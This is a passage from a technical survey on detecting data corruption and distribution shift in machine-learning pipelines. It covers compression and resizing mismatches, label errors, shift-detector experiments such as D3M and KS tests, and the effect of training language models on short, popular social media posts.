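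The researchers also trained a generator on church photos that the dataset's makers had compressed at quality 75. Compressing the generator's output at quality 87 improved its score from 4.00 to 3.48. The generator had learned to reproduce some, but not all, of the compression marks in the photos.

A fixed test image works for detecting compression by the operator's own code, as it does for resizing. For files from elsewhere, the metadata helps a little. A JPEG file must contain the step sizes of its last compression to be readable, so a script can flag files with unusual step sizes. But the file needn't record earlier compressions, and the step sizes are lost once the pipeline converts the image to another format.

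### Different code for training and use

Opening a JPEG file reverses these steps, but libraries do this with slightly different arithmetic, some of it chosen for speed. *SysNoise* (2023) measured how much such mismatches between training and serving degrade model performance. It trained more than 20 image models with one fixed set of tools, then swapped individual processing steps at test time. The swaps included four decoders and 11 resizing methods.

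ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, normally got 76.39% of the test photos right in ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories. Changing the decoder lowered its accuracy by 0.98 percentage points, and changing the resizing method lowered it by 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst. All the mismatches together, including some inside the model, reduced its accuracy by 3.95 points, to below that of ResNet-34, a smaller model. The worst resizing method alone reduced the accuracy of a tiny network for microcontrollers by 9.31 points. But changing the decoder hardly affected models that locate objects in a picture.

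A second experiment trained ResNet-50 separately with each resizing method. Some of the resulting accuracies, in percent, were:

| Trained with | Used with Pillow bilinear | Used with Pillow nearest | Used with OpenCV bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 72.2 | 75.3 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.9 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| A random mixture | 76.2 | 75.9 | 76.4 |

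"Nearest" is the crude method that keeps single pixels. A model trained on its output does nearly as well as the others if it also receives such images in use, so most of the harm comes from a mismatch between training and use. This makes repairs risky. Switching the live service to a proper method without retraining lowers that model's accuracy from 76.0% to 74.9%.

Training on a random mixture of methods made the model much less sensitive. General remedies didn't help reliably. One of them, which adapts a model to incoming data while it runs, increased the loss that a changed decoder caused in ResNet-50 from 0.98 to 4.81 points.

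Detecting a fall in accuracy from 76.4% to 75.4% with 80% power takes about 30,000 labelled photos before the change and as many after it, by the same calculation as for the z-test. A more direct check is to run the same file through both code paths and subtract the pixel values. A single photo can reveal the mismatch this way before the model goes into service.

It is hard to decide which differences to tolerate. *SysNoise* had to magnify its difference images to make the differences visible, so a tolerance set by eye would miss faults that lower accuracy by a point. It might be better to run a few thousand photos through both paths and count how often the model's answer changes, which also requires no labels. *SysNoise* rates decoder and resizing mismatches as very frequent, but its experiments simulated them by swapping libraries, so they don't measure how often these mismatches occur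 in real deployments.

### Blur, darkness and other damage

The standard test of ordinary distortions dates from 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation photos, each at five severities. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, covers noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as JPEG compression and pixelation. For each kind of damage c, they added up a model's error rates E over the five severities s and divided by the sum for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

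CE_c = (Σₛ E_{s,c}) / (Σₛ E_{s,c} for AlexNet).

The average over the 15 kinds, in percent, is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7.

ResNet-50 was also better on clean photos, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, so its lower error on damaged photos doesn't by itself show greater robustness. Suppose some kind of damage raises AlexNet's error rate to 80% and ResNet-50's to 61.4%. ResNet-50's error rate is then 77% of AlexNet's, although it has risen by 37.5 points and AlexNet's by only 36.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated a relative score from the increases in error, on which ResNet-50 got 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that robustness had barely changed. Some larger networks of the time did better on both scores.

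They also tested very small changes. When they rescaled a photo gradually, frame by frame, ResNet-18 changed its top answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

These models are old, and more recent experiments apply similar damage to the images given to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark with 14 kinds of damage on which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. The finding that better accuracy accounts for most of the improvement on damaged images may therefore not apply to vision-language models.

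Results for compression differ. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small models on four-choice questions about photos of food, under six kinds of phone-camera distortion. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) used the same six kinds and found that JPEG compression, blur, rotation and resampling barely affected accuracy. In severe darkness, accuracy was about 60% for models with two billion parameters and 80% for one with seven billion, compared with 88% to 94% overall. The larger model also did 13 points better than the smallest at the heaviest compression, which suggests that compression did reduce the smallest model's accuracy somewhat.

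*Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that JPEG compression and motion blur reduced performance dramatically. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Choosing among four dishes requires little detail, while Velayuthan and Tavakkoli scored free text partly by its word overlap with a reference, so a change of wording could count as a loss. Sample size also matters, because an accuracy of 90% on 100 photos per condition, the number used in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, has a margin of error of about six points, far more than the losses in *SysNoise*.

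Distortions seem to reduce performance more on tasks that depend on fine detail. *VaaWIT* (2026), a paper on translating text inside web images, reports that halving the resolution reduced performance by 6.4% for its own system and 10.7% for a conventionally trained one.

Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, asked nine models which of two marked points in a photo was closer to the camera. Saving the photos at JPEG qualities of 70, 80 and 90, which people can hardly tell apart, changed the models' ranking considerably. On a benchmark of general knowledge questions about pictures, only one pair of models changed places. However, the depth test is small and the scores are close. In the standard setting, two correct answers separated second place from sixth. The experiment shows that barely visible differences in compression can change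 individual answers, but not that they make the models worse on average.

A blurred or dark photo usually cannot be checked directly, because no undamaged version exists to compare it with. Camera metadata may record a long exposure or a high ISO setting, and a script can measure average brightness, but neither distinguishes a failing sensor from a photo taken at night. A printed test chart helps only where someone can put it in front of the camera, as in a factory.

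Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, the larger model's stated confidence on dark images was barely better than chance (0.5) at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.51 to 0.56. A signal from inside the same model averaged 0.98 across all conditions, so operators who can read that signal have some warning.

### Pictures that have passed through social platforms

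A platform applies several of these changes in a row. According to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025), platforms usually compress pictures as JPEGs and resize those above some limit, such as 2,048 pixels. The study, which is about fake-image detectors, notes that the edges of JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks can resemble traces of forgery.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on such detectors in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*. They sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated pictures through eight services, including WhatsApp, Facebook, X and Telegram, two to six times each. They then tested 17 specialised detectors and 10 vision-language models on the originals and the copies.

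| | AI images recognised, originals | AI images recognised, after sharing | Real images recognised, originals | Real images recognised, after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (detector) | 98.29% | 0.88% | 88.22% | 98.85% |
| DRCT-ConvB (detector) | 93.52% | 92.82% | 95.52% | 95.09% |
| GPT-4o | 96.30% | 79.41% | 92.68% | 90.01% |

SAFE scored highest on original AI images. After sharing, it labelled almost every image real, which gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced set, no better than chance. DRCT-ConvB's performance hardly changed. But a detector that resists one kind of damage may not resist another. DIRE recognised about 90% of AI images both before and after sharing, but only 1.42% once someone had printed, displayed or projected them and then scanned or photographed the result.

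People also did worse. Participants who judged everyday scenes recognised 65% of AI images when shown originals and 47% when shown shared copies. Their recognition rate rose back to 66% after they looked at a few more examples.

When SAFE fails, the share of pictures it flags falls from 55% to 1%, which would be easy to notice without labels if it happened suddenly. But a developer who tests the detector on original pictures and then releases it on a platform never sees that drop in the live data, because those pictures were compressed from the first day. The flagged share starts near 1%, which could simply mean that few users post AI images. The developer has to send the test set through the platform before release, as Li and colleagues did. *TrueFake* (2025) provides a larger collection for this purpose, with 180,000 pictures shared on Telegram, Facebook and X.

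An operator can also monitor how a platform treats pictures by uploading the same test image every day, downloading it and comparing its pixels with the previous day's copy. This reveals a new compression setting as soon as it applies to that account, but not what happened to another user's photo on its way to the platform. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) points out that platforms often strip metadata, so it rarely provides this information. Without it, the operator can only compare the statistics of many pictures.

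### Wrong labels

An undamaged photo can still have the wrong label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for such errors in ten well-known datasets, six of them image sets. They focused on test data, which researchers use to decide which model is best and generally assume to be correct.

They chose candidates with a procedure called confident learning. First, a model assigns each example a probability for every category. The model must not have been trained on that example. This can be ensured by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others, or by using a model trained on separate data.

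Next, the procedure sets each category's threshold to the average probability that the model gives that category on examples with that label. Categories on which the model is generally unsure therefore get lower thresholds. Suppose the threshold for "boot" is 0.7, and a photo labelled "sandal" gets 0.85 for boot and 0.10 for sandal. The procedure counts the photo as a probable boot with the wrong label. It counts all examples this way in a table of given labels against probable true labels, then uses the table to estimate ρ, the share of wrong labels.

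The last step ranks the examples by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. For the photo above, this is 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75. In a set of n examples, the ρn examples with the lowest values become the candidates.

Northcutt and colleagues showed each candidate to five paid online workers and counted it as an error if fewer than three agreed with the given label. On average, about half the candidates were errors, and the estimated error rate across the ten datasets averaged at least 3.3%. The rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photos, the workers confirmed 2,916 of the 5,440 candidates as errors.

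The procedure also missed many errors. Experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet photos and found label problems in 16% of those it had not flagged. This suggests that the true rate for ImageNet is closer to 20% and that the confirmed errors are under a third of the total. But more than half of the unflagged photos with label problems showed two categories at once, so their labels were incomplete rather than wrong.

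Correcting the label errors left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but nearly reversed it on the photos with a clear correction. On those photos, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and the smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the systematic mistakes of the people who label the data. Their method may exaggerate the reversal, because a ResNet-50 proposed the corrections, which favours models that make similar predictions. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of photos with a clear correction rose from about 3% to 9%.

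By 2021 the datasets containing these errors had been in use for a long time. ImageNet's validation set dated from 2012, the small-image set CIFAR-10 from 2009 and MNIST from 1998. Some earlier studies had noticed problems in ImageNet, but checking everything by hand is slow. At the experts' pace of 67 seconds per photo, one person would need about 930 hours to go through the validation set once. The workers spent roughly 38 hours in total checking the candidates.

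Most wrong labels can't be checked directly, because there is no second code path whose output can be compared with them. A script can find formal faults, such as the two ImageNet categories that are both called "maillot". The rest can be found only by human review or by statistical screening, which looks for labels that differ from the model's predictions. If the people who labelled the training data made the same mistake consistently, the model learns that mistake and its predictions match the wrong labels, so screening misses them.

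## Experiments that test shift detectors

The formulas for sample size apply to one column with a known distribution. A colour photo has thousands of pixel values, and no formula predicts how they change when a camera slips on its mount. Researchers therefore alter a dataset and count how often a detector raises an alarm. They know exactly what changed and when, which operators of live pipelines rarely know, but their results depend on the changes they chose.

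### Reducing pictures to a few numbers

Later studies still start from the comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, which is several years old. It tested shift detectors on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour photos. Each detector reduces every picture to a few numbers, then tests whether those numbers have the same distribution in the reference and new pictures.

For the reduction, the researchers tried several methods:

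- Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the 32 combinations of pixels that vary most.
- An autoencoder is a network that squeezes a picture into a few numbers (again 32) and rebuilds it from them. They used both trained and untrained ones.
- A classifier already trained on the ten categories supplies its ten output probabilities.
- A domain classifier learns to tell reference pictures from new ones. It trains on half of the pictures, and a test then checks whether it beats coin-tossing on the other half.

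They also ran the tests on raw pixels for comparison.

The main test was the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which compares one number at a time. If F(z) is the share of pictures with a value of at most z, the test measures the largest gap between the two sets:

Z = max |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|.

If 30% of reference pictures and 45% of new ones get a "boot" probability of 0.2 or less, the gap at that point is 0.15. Unlike the z-test, the KS test can detect a change in spread when the average stays the same. A Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of tests.

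The alternative was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares all the numbers at once. It takes the average similarity of two reference pictures, adds the average similarity of two new ones, and subtracts twice the average similarity of a reference picture and a new one. If nothing has changed, mixed pairs are on average as similar as the others, so the result is close to zero.

The researchers simulated shifts by rotating, moving and zooming pictures, adding noise, removing pictures of one category, or including adversarial examples. They applied most of these changes to 10%, 50% or 100% of the new pictures. The table gives the share of runs with an alarm, averaged over all the simulated shifts, when the permitted false alarm rate was 5%.

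| Method | 10 new pictures | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier probabilities, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| PCA, KS | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

The trained classifier did best overall, and an operator who runs a classifier already has one. Part of the reason is probably that it requires fewer tests, so each can use a less strict threshold. Its ten output probabilities require ten tests, each at the 0.5% level, while the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 photo require 3,072 tests, each at less than 0.002%. The domain classifier, by contrast, has to learn what changed from half of a small sample.

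There is also a theoretical reason to look for shifts in a classifier's outputs. Lipton and colleagues had shown earlier that when only the mix of labels changes, the distribution of the outputs changes too, provided the classifier's pattern of mistakes meets a mild condition. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also worked for rotations and strong noise, which this result doesn't cover.

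The averages conceal large differences between kinds of damage. With the classifier's probabilities, the shares of runs with an alarm were:

| Damage | 100 new pictures | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, sd 1 | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise, sd 10 | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Noise, sd 100 | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
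| Pictures of one category removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 30 runs, covering two image sets, three shares of affected pictures and five random splits. So even with 10,000 pictures, the detector raised an alarm for the weakest noise in 3 of 30 runs, when chance alone would produce one or two. Missing this noise may not matter, because the detector uses only the classifier's outputs. Noise that doesn't change those outputs can't trigger the detector, but it doesn't cause wrong answers either.

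The detector has more trouble when only a few pictures are damaged. When 10% of the pictures were damaged, it raised an alarm in 25% of runs with 100 pictures and 66% of runs with 10,000. When all of them were damaged, it raised an alarm in 64% and 86% of runs, respectively. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers when few pictures are affected. They didn't test recompression or a change of resizing function, so their results give little evidence of how well the detector would catch the most common faults in image pipelines.

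### Deciding whether a detected change does harm

Rabanser and colleagues also proposed a way to check whether a shift is harmful. The domain classifier ranks the new pictures by how confidently it assigns them to the new data. Someone labels the top-ranked pictures, and the operator compares the model's answers with those labels. If the model is often wrong on these most unusual pictures, the shift is probably harmful.

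The model was far less accurate on MNIST digits with medium rotations, movements and zooms than on the reference data. With COIL-100, a set of photos of 100 objects on a turntable, the tests easily detected a change that did not make the classifier less accurate. The reference photos showed each object from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the new ones showed it from 180 to 355 degrees.

The tests raised an alarm on MNIST's original split into training and test data, which was supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance) of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The harm check found no effect on the classifier, so an engineer would call this a false alarm even though the statistical finding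 was correct.

The check requires labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the pictures, or 10 to 100 in a batch of 10,000. However, it can exaggerate the harm from a fault because it measures accuracy only on the strangest pictures. Suppose a fault rotates 10% of the pictures and the model gets half of those wrong. The check would show an accuracy of about 50%, while overall accuracy would have fallen by less than five points. The check would still help an engineer find the rotated pictures.

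### Using disagreement as the alarm

D3M, the monitor by Nguyen and colleagues whose guarantees are uninformative for large networks, is designed to work without any labels. It has three stages.

The developers train a network whose last layer gives each category's score as a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a variance. The model's ordinary prediction is the category with the highest average probability.

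**Calibrate.** D3M repeatedly draws a batch of m inputs from held-out reference data. For each batch, it samples K complete sets of alternative answers from the score distributions. If ȳᵢ is the ordinary prediction for input i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the answer in set k, the batch's maximum disagreement rate is

φ = maxₖ (1/m) × (number of inputs with ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ).

The rates from all the batches form the reference distribution.

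During deployment, D3M calculates the same rate for each new batch and raises an alarm if that rate reaches the 1 − α quantile of the reference rates. Suppose α is 10% and nine out of ten reference batches of 50 inputs had a rate below 18%. If one set of alternative answers differs from the ordinary predictions on 13 of the 50 inputs in a new batch, the rate is 26% and the alarm goes off.

Because only the last layer varies, the sampled models are too similar to disagree much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a setting called the temperature to flatten the models' probabilities, then draw each answer at random from them. Much of the measured disagreement then reflects uncertainty in the model's predictions, so a damaged picture that the model gets wrong with high confidence adds little to it.

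Researchers tested D3M on two image sets where the model's accuracy is known to fall. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photos for the CIFAR-10 categories, assembled in a subtly different way. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their slides differently. These differences are closer to unintended noise than artificial rotations are. The table gives the share of new batches that raised an alarm.

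| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Deep ensemble | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Black-box shift detection | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |

Black-box shift detection tests the classifier's outputs, the approach that did best in *Failing Loudly*. On 50 photos from CIFAR-10.1, it raised an alarm about 10% of the time, which is no more than its permitted false alarm rate. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, did as well as D3M or slightly better in most comparisons, but it has to retrain a network on each new batch, which requires the original training data. A hospital may not be allowed to keep that data on the machine that runs the model.

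D3M's false alarm rate on reference data stayed below 10% in these experiments, but only because the researchers chose the temperature to keep it low. Too high a temperature can make the monitor raise an alarm on everything. Small batches can also cause false alarms. With 10 images, the disagreement rate can only be a multiple of 10%, so many reference batches may lie exactly on the threshold, which the rule counts as an alarm.

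A hospital department that does 20 scans a day would fill a batch of 50 in two and a half days. At its Camelyon17 detection rate, D3M would almost certainly raise an alarm on the first full batch after the lab changed its stain. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it would also raise a false alarm every 25 days on average.

On a small table of heart disease patients, D3M was erratic. It detected 38% of batches of 10 patients, 25% of batches of 20 and 69% of batches of 50, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points between runs.

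The public datasets all contain harmful shifts, so they can't show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records and a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on data from each later half-year. Its accuracy hardly fell, and with α at 5%, D3M raised few alarms while several other methods raised many. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures of that group and other age groups. Accuracy clearly fell as the share of other patients grew, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

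This is some of the better evidence that a monitor without labels can distinguish harmful shift from harmless shift, but it comes from one set of hospital records, with one harmless change over time and one harmful change that the researchers created by selecting patients. The model's predictions were presumably less certain for age groups missing from its training data, which is the situation D3M suits best.

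### Thirty days without a fault

An operator runs a detector every day, so a method that looks good in a single test may still raise too many alarms. Singh (2026) simulated daily use in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* with the Adult Income dataset, a table of about 30,000 people with 14 features. For 30 days, each detector compared a random daily sample with the same reference data. Nothing had changed, so every alarm was false. In a second experiment, the ages in the samples rose gradually over ten days, by 5 to 20 years in total.

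Besides KS, MMD and a domain classifier, the study tested the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two probability densities directly, without first estimating each one. PSI sorts the reference values into ten bins of equal size. If pᵢ is the share of reference values in bin i and qᵢ the share of new ones, then

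PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

and the usual rule is to raise an alarm above 0.2. The drift results are for 200 rows a day.

| Detector | False alarm days in 30, 50 rows a day | False alarm days in 30, 200 rows a day | Drift days with alarm, 5 years | Drift days with alarm, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
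| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

PSI raised a false alarm every day with small samples because its threshold is the same for every sample size. With ten bins and n new rows, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n. For 50 rows that is 0.18, so at least one of 14 features will nearly always exceed 0.2. With 100 rows, the same reasoning predicts false alarms on about one day in five, but Singh counted 29 in 30 days. Rare categories, or the way the software handled empty bins, may explain the extra alarms. There were no false alarms with 300 or more rows.

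The KS test did best. When the ages rose evenly over the ten days, it first raised an alarm after a rise of roughly four years, or about 0.3 standard deviations, whatever the final size of the drift. This is in line with the theory, since a z-test corrected for 14 features would need about 150 rows to detect such a rise against a large reference set.

MMD raised no false alarms, but it also never detected the drift. Singh attributes the missed detections to its default settings. One likely cause is that MMD measures the distance between people across all 14 columns, including a census weight that often exceeds 100,000. The description of the data preparation mentions no rescaling, and without it, a 20-year difference in age would barely change the distance.

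The study also states that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but its tables show identical results with and without the correction at every sample size. A single test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but MMD averaged about 0.2 even when supposedly uncorrected. The stricter threshold seems to have been used both times. That threshold was also miscalculated, since 0.05/14 is 0.0036, not 0.007.

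These mistakes don't affect the PSI result, but they make the other methods' low false alarm rates lower than an operator running uncorrected tests should expect. The recommendations apply to tables. Singh injected the drift artificially and changed only one column, which favours methods that test columns separately. No model made predictions in the experiment, so it can't show whether any of the detected changes would have done harm.

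### Adding one label per round

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, by Zhang and colleagues, measures harm directly, using a few true labels to correct a second model's labels. In their experiments, each round supplied 1 labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. They allowed a 25% probability of ever raising a false alarm, which is a high limit.

In one experiment, a small network classified CIFAR-10 photos as the noise gradually increased, and a larger network supplied extra labels. The small network's average error since the start passed the tolerated limit in round 600. The new method raised an alarm at about round 760. A monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about round 800, and a monitor that used no labels never raised one during the experiment.

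In a second experiment, a small language model answered questions from several benchmarks. From round 200, the researchers gave it harder questions that a larger model had failed to answer. Its average error passed the limit in round 280. The new method raised an alarm at about round 500, and the monitor that used true labels raised one at about round 530.

The extra unlabelled data shortened the delay by about 20% in the photo experiment and 12% with the language model. The remaining delay was still long, as the image classifier processed 2,560 photos between rounds 600 and 760. The limit applies to the average error since the start, so the current error had already been above it for some time before round 600.

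A better second model helps. With a fixed weight on its labels, the alarm for the language model came at round 528 when a model with three billion parameters supplied them, and at round 461 when GPT-4.1 did. Zhang and colleagues also let the weight η adapt to how useful those labels are. With n true labels and N unlabelled inputs per round, the best weight is

η = Cov(true error, estimated error) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(estimated error)].

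If the second model's labels contain no information about the true errors, the covariance is zero and the monitor gives them no weight. With the adaptive weight, the alarms came earlier, at rounds 509 and 450. When the second model was poor, the adaptive weight performed about as well as true labels alone, while a fixed weight could do worse.

D3M detected a change from 50 unlabelled images, while this method needed thousands of inputs and some labels. This may be because the change to the new hospital's slides was complete from the first image onward, while the noise in the photos grew slowly. D3M may also raise a false alarm on one reference batch in ten, and it doesn't measure the error rate. Zhang and colleagues limit the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life. A bank that responds to an alarm by retraining an expensive model might prefer the slower method, while a hospital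 that only has someone check ten slides might prefer D3M.

### Errors that follow a pattern

These experiments mostly corrupt new inputs and leave the training data clean. SAVAGE, the program by Zhu and colleagues that searches for the most damaging errors, instead corrupts the training data and tests the resulting model on clean data.

SAVAGE describes an error as a rule, such as "delete this value if the person is self-employed and over 50". It starts with conditions on single columns, keeps the most damaging ones and adds more columns. For each combination, it adjusts the ranges and the probability of an error, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs. The user can limit the share of affected rows and exclude rules that seem unrealistic.

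Zhu and colleagues report severe damage from about 5% corrupted data, but their direct comparison with random errors starts at 10%. The comparison uses the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. For the random errors, they tried 100 versions and kept the worst. The figures are for logistic regression, a simple standard classifier.

| Share of data corrupted | AUC, random errors | AUC, errors found by SAVAGE |
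|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Automatic data cleaning often failed to repair the damage. When fewer than 10% of the values in a single column were missing, AUC still fell by more than 0.05 with most cleaning methods. Some prediction methods attach a margin of error to each prediction. After SAVAGE deleted about a fifth of the values in one column, margins meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89% to 92% of the time. A monitor that relies on such margins would underestimate the model's uncertainty.

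Accidental errors, however, aren't chosen to do the most damage. For one dataset on employee resignations, Zhu and colleagues tried all 5,619 combinations of columns on which missing values could depend, each with the most damaging settings they could find. The AUC fell by less than 0.08 in 4,885 of them (87%) and by 0.24 or more in only 16. Accidental errors with the same dependencies but less damaging settings would presumably lower the AUC even less.

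These percentages are not probabilities, because accidents don't affect random combinations of columns. All 16 of the worst combinations made missing values depend on the label and on the missing value itself. A crashed logging server is unlikely to do that, since its crashes don't depend on which employees will resign. But human procedures can, as in the loan data Zhu and colleagues mention, which lack repayment histories for the groups most likely to default.

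In one example, SAVAGE took a table of 905 people and deleted values for those with diabetes who had no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. With errors in up to 10% of the rows, the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell from 0.95 to 0.81, compared with 0.88 for an error pattern that other researchers had written by hand. The experiments don't test whether a detector would find such errors.

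If the column used to be complete, an engineer could detect up to 90 new blanks by counting them. The count would be the same if the blanks were random and nearly harmless, so the engineer would have to compare them with the labels to learn how serious they are. Wrong labels are harder to detect. With 15% errors of the worst kind in the labels of the income data, every cleaning method ended with an AUC below 0.6. The inputs hadn't changed, so a two-sample test on them would not have detected the errors.

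## Experiments with social media and machine-written text in training data

Language models need no labels for most of their training. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text, so the correct answer is the token that comes next. Nobody can mislabel such data, so a check for noise has no wrong labels to find. A model may still get worse by training on a collection of posts, even if every post is an exact copy of what someone wrote.

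### Short, popular posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this with a million public posts from X (formerly Twitter), which they sorted into junk and control posts in two ways.

The first method sorted posts by engagement and length. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. These groups are opposite extremes, as only 1.3% of posts have more than 100 tokens and only 2.8% have more than 500 interactions. The control posts totaled 1.22 million tokens, and the researchers sampled the same number of tokens from the junk posts.

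The second method classified posts by their content. GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasting about exotic holidays. Its labels matched those of three human annotators in 76% of cases, on a sample where random guessing would match about half.

The researchers then trained four existing models on mixtures of the two groups. Each model went through the posts three times and then had a short round of instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers). The table gives scores for Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. In one test, the model answers school science questions step by step, and in the other, it has to find and combine information in long texts.

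| Share of junk | Science, sorted by engagement | Long texts, sorted by engagement | Science, sorted by content | Long texts, sorted by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

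The science test has 1,172 questions, so each score has a margin of error of two to three points. A 20% share of popular junk therefore did no measurable harm. When the researchers sorted posts by content, a 20% share of good posts prevented almost all of the harm.

The effect was smaller in some other models. On the science questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 88.0 after training on control posts only and 83.5 after training on junk sorted by engagement, while Qwen3 4B scored 90.3 and 86.4. Xing and colleagues also report a rise in "dark" personality traits, but mostly in Llama. Its psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on control posts and to 75.7 after training on junk, while Qwen2.5 7B's stayed at about 1 or below.

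The long, ignored posts are an unusual control group. Two further comparisons, also with Llama 3, used random posts from X and cleaned web pages from the C4 collection.

| Training text | Science | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, ignored posts | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

On the science questions, training on random posts lowered scores no more than training on clean web pages. About half of the 20-point loss from junk therefore seems to come from the extra training itself. On long texts, web pages lowered scores only a little, but random posts caused 17.5 of the 22.9 points lost with junk. This is probably largely because the posts are short, since half of all posts have 30 tokens or fewer.

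The junk-trained model did worse on reasoning partly because it often skipped the steps. It gave no reasoning in about three-quarters of its wrong answers. The gap between it and the control model was 14.9 points when the test asked for steps, but 4.6 points when it didn't.

The size of the loss depended at least as much on the training settings as on the data, so inspecting the posts alone could not have predicted it. With a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) ten times smaller, junk lowered the long-text score from 91.9 to 87.6. With a learning rate ten times larger, the model scored 40.3 even when trained on the control posts, and 11.6 when trained on junk.

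Later tuning repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased the junk-trained model's instruction tuning tenfold, to 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The model still scored 17.3 points below the original on science questions and 9 points below it on long texts. Further training on clean web text helped less. They deliberately used general-purpose data that didn't resemble the tests, so training on worked examples of reasoning might repair more of the damage.

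Fortune (2025) noted in October that the study had not yet been peer reviewed, and no independent replication seems to have appeared since. The experiment shows that a small update consisting entirely of short posts can harm a finished model, but Xing and colleagues didn't test or claim to show what the same posts do as a small part of the trillions of tokens used in full training.

### What a check on the posts could have found

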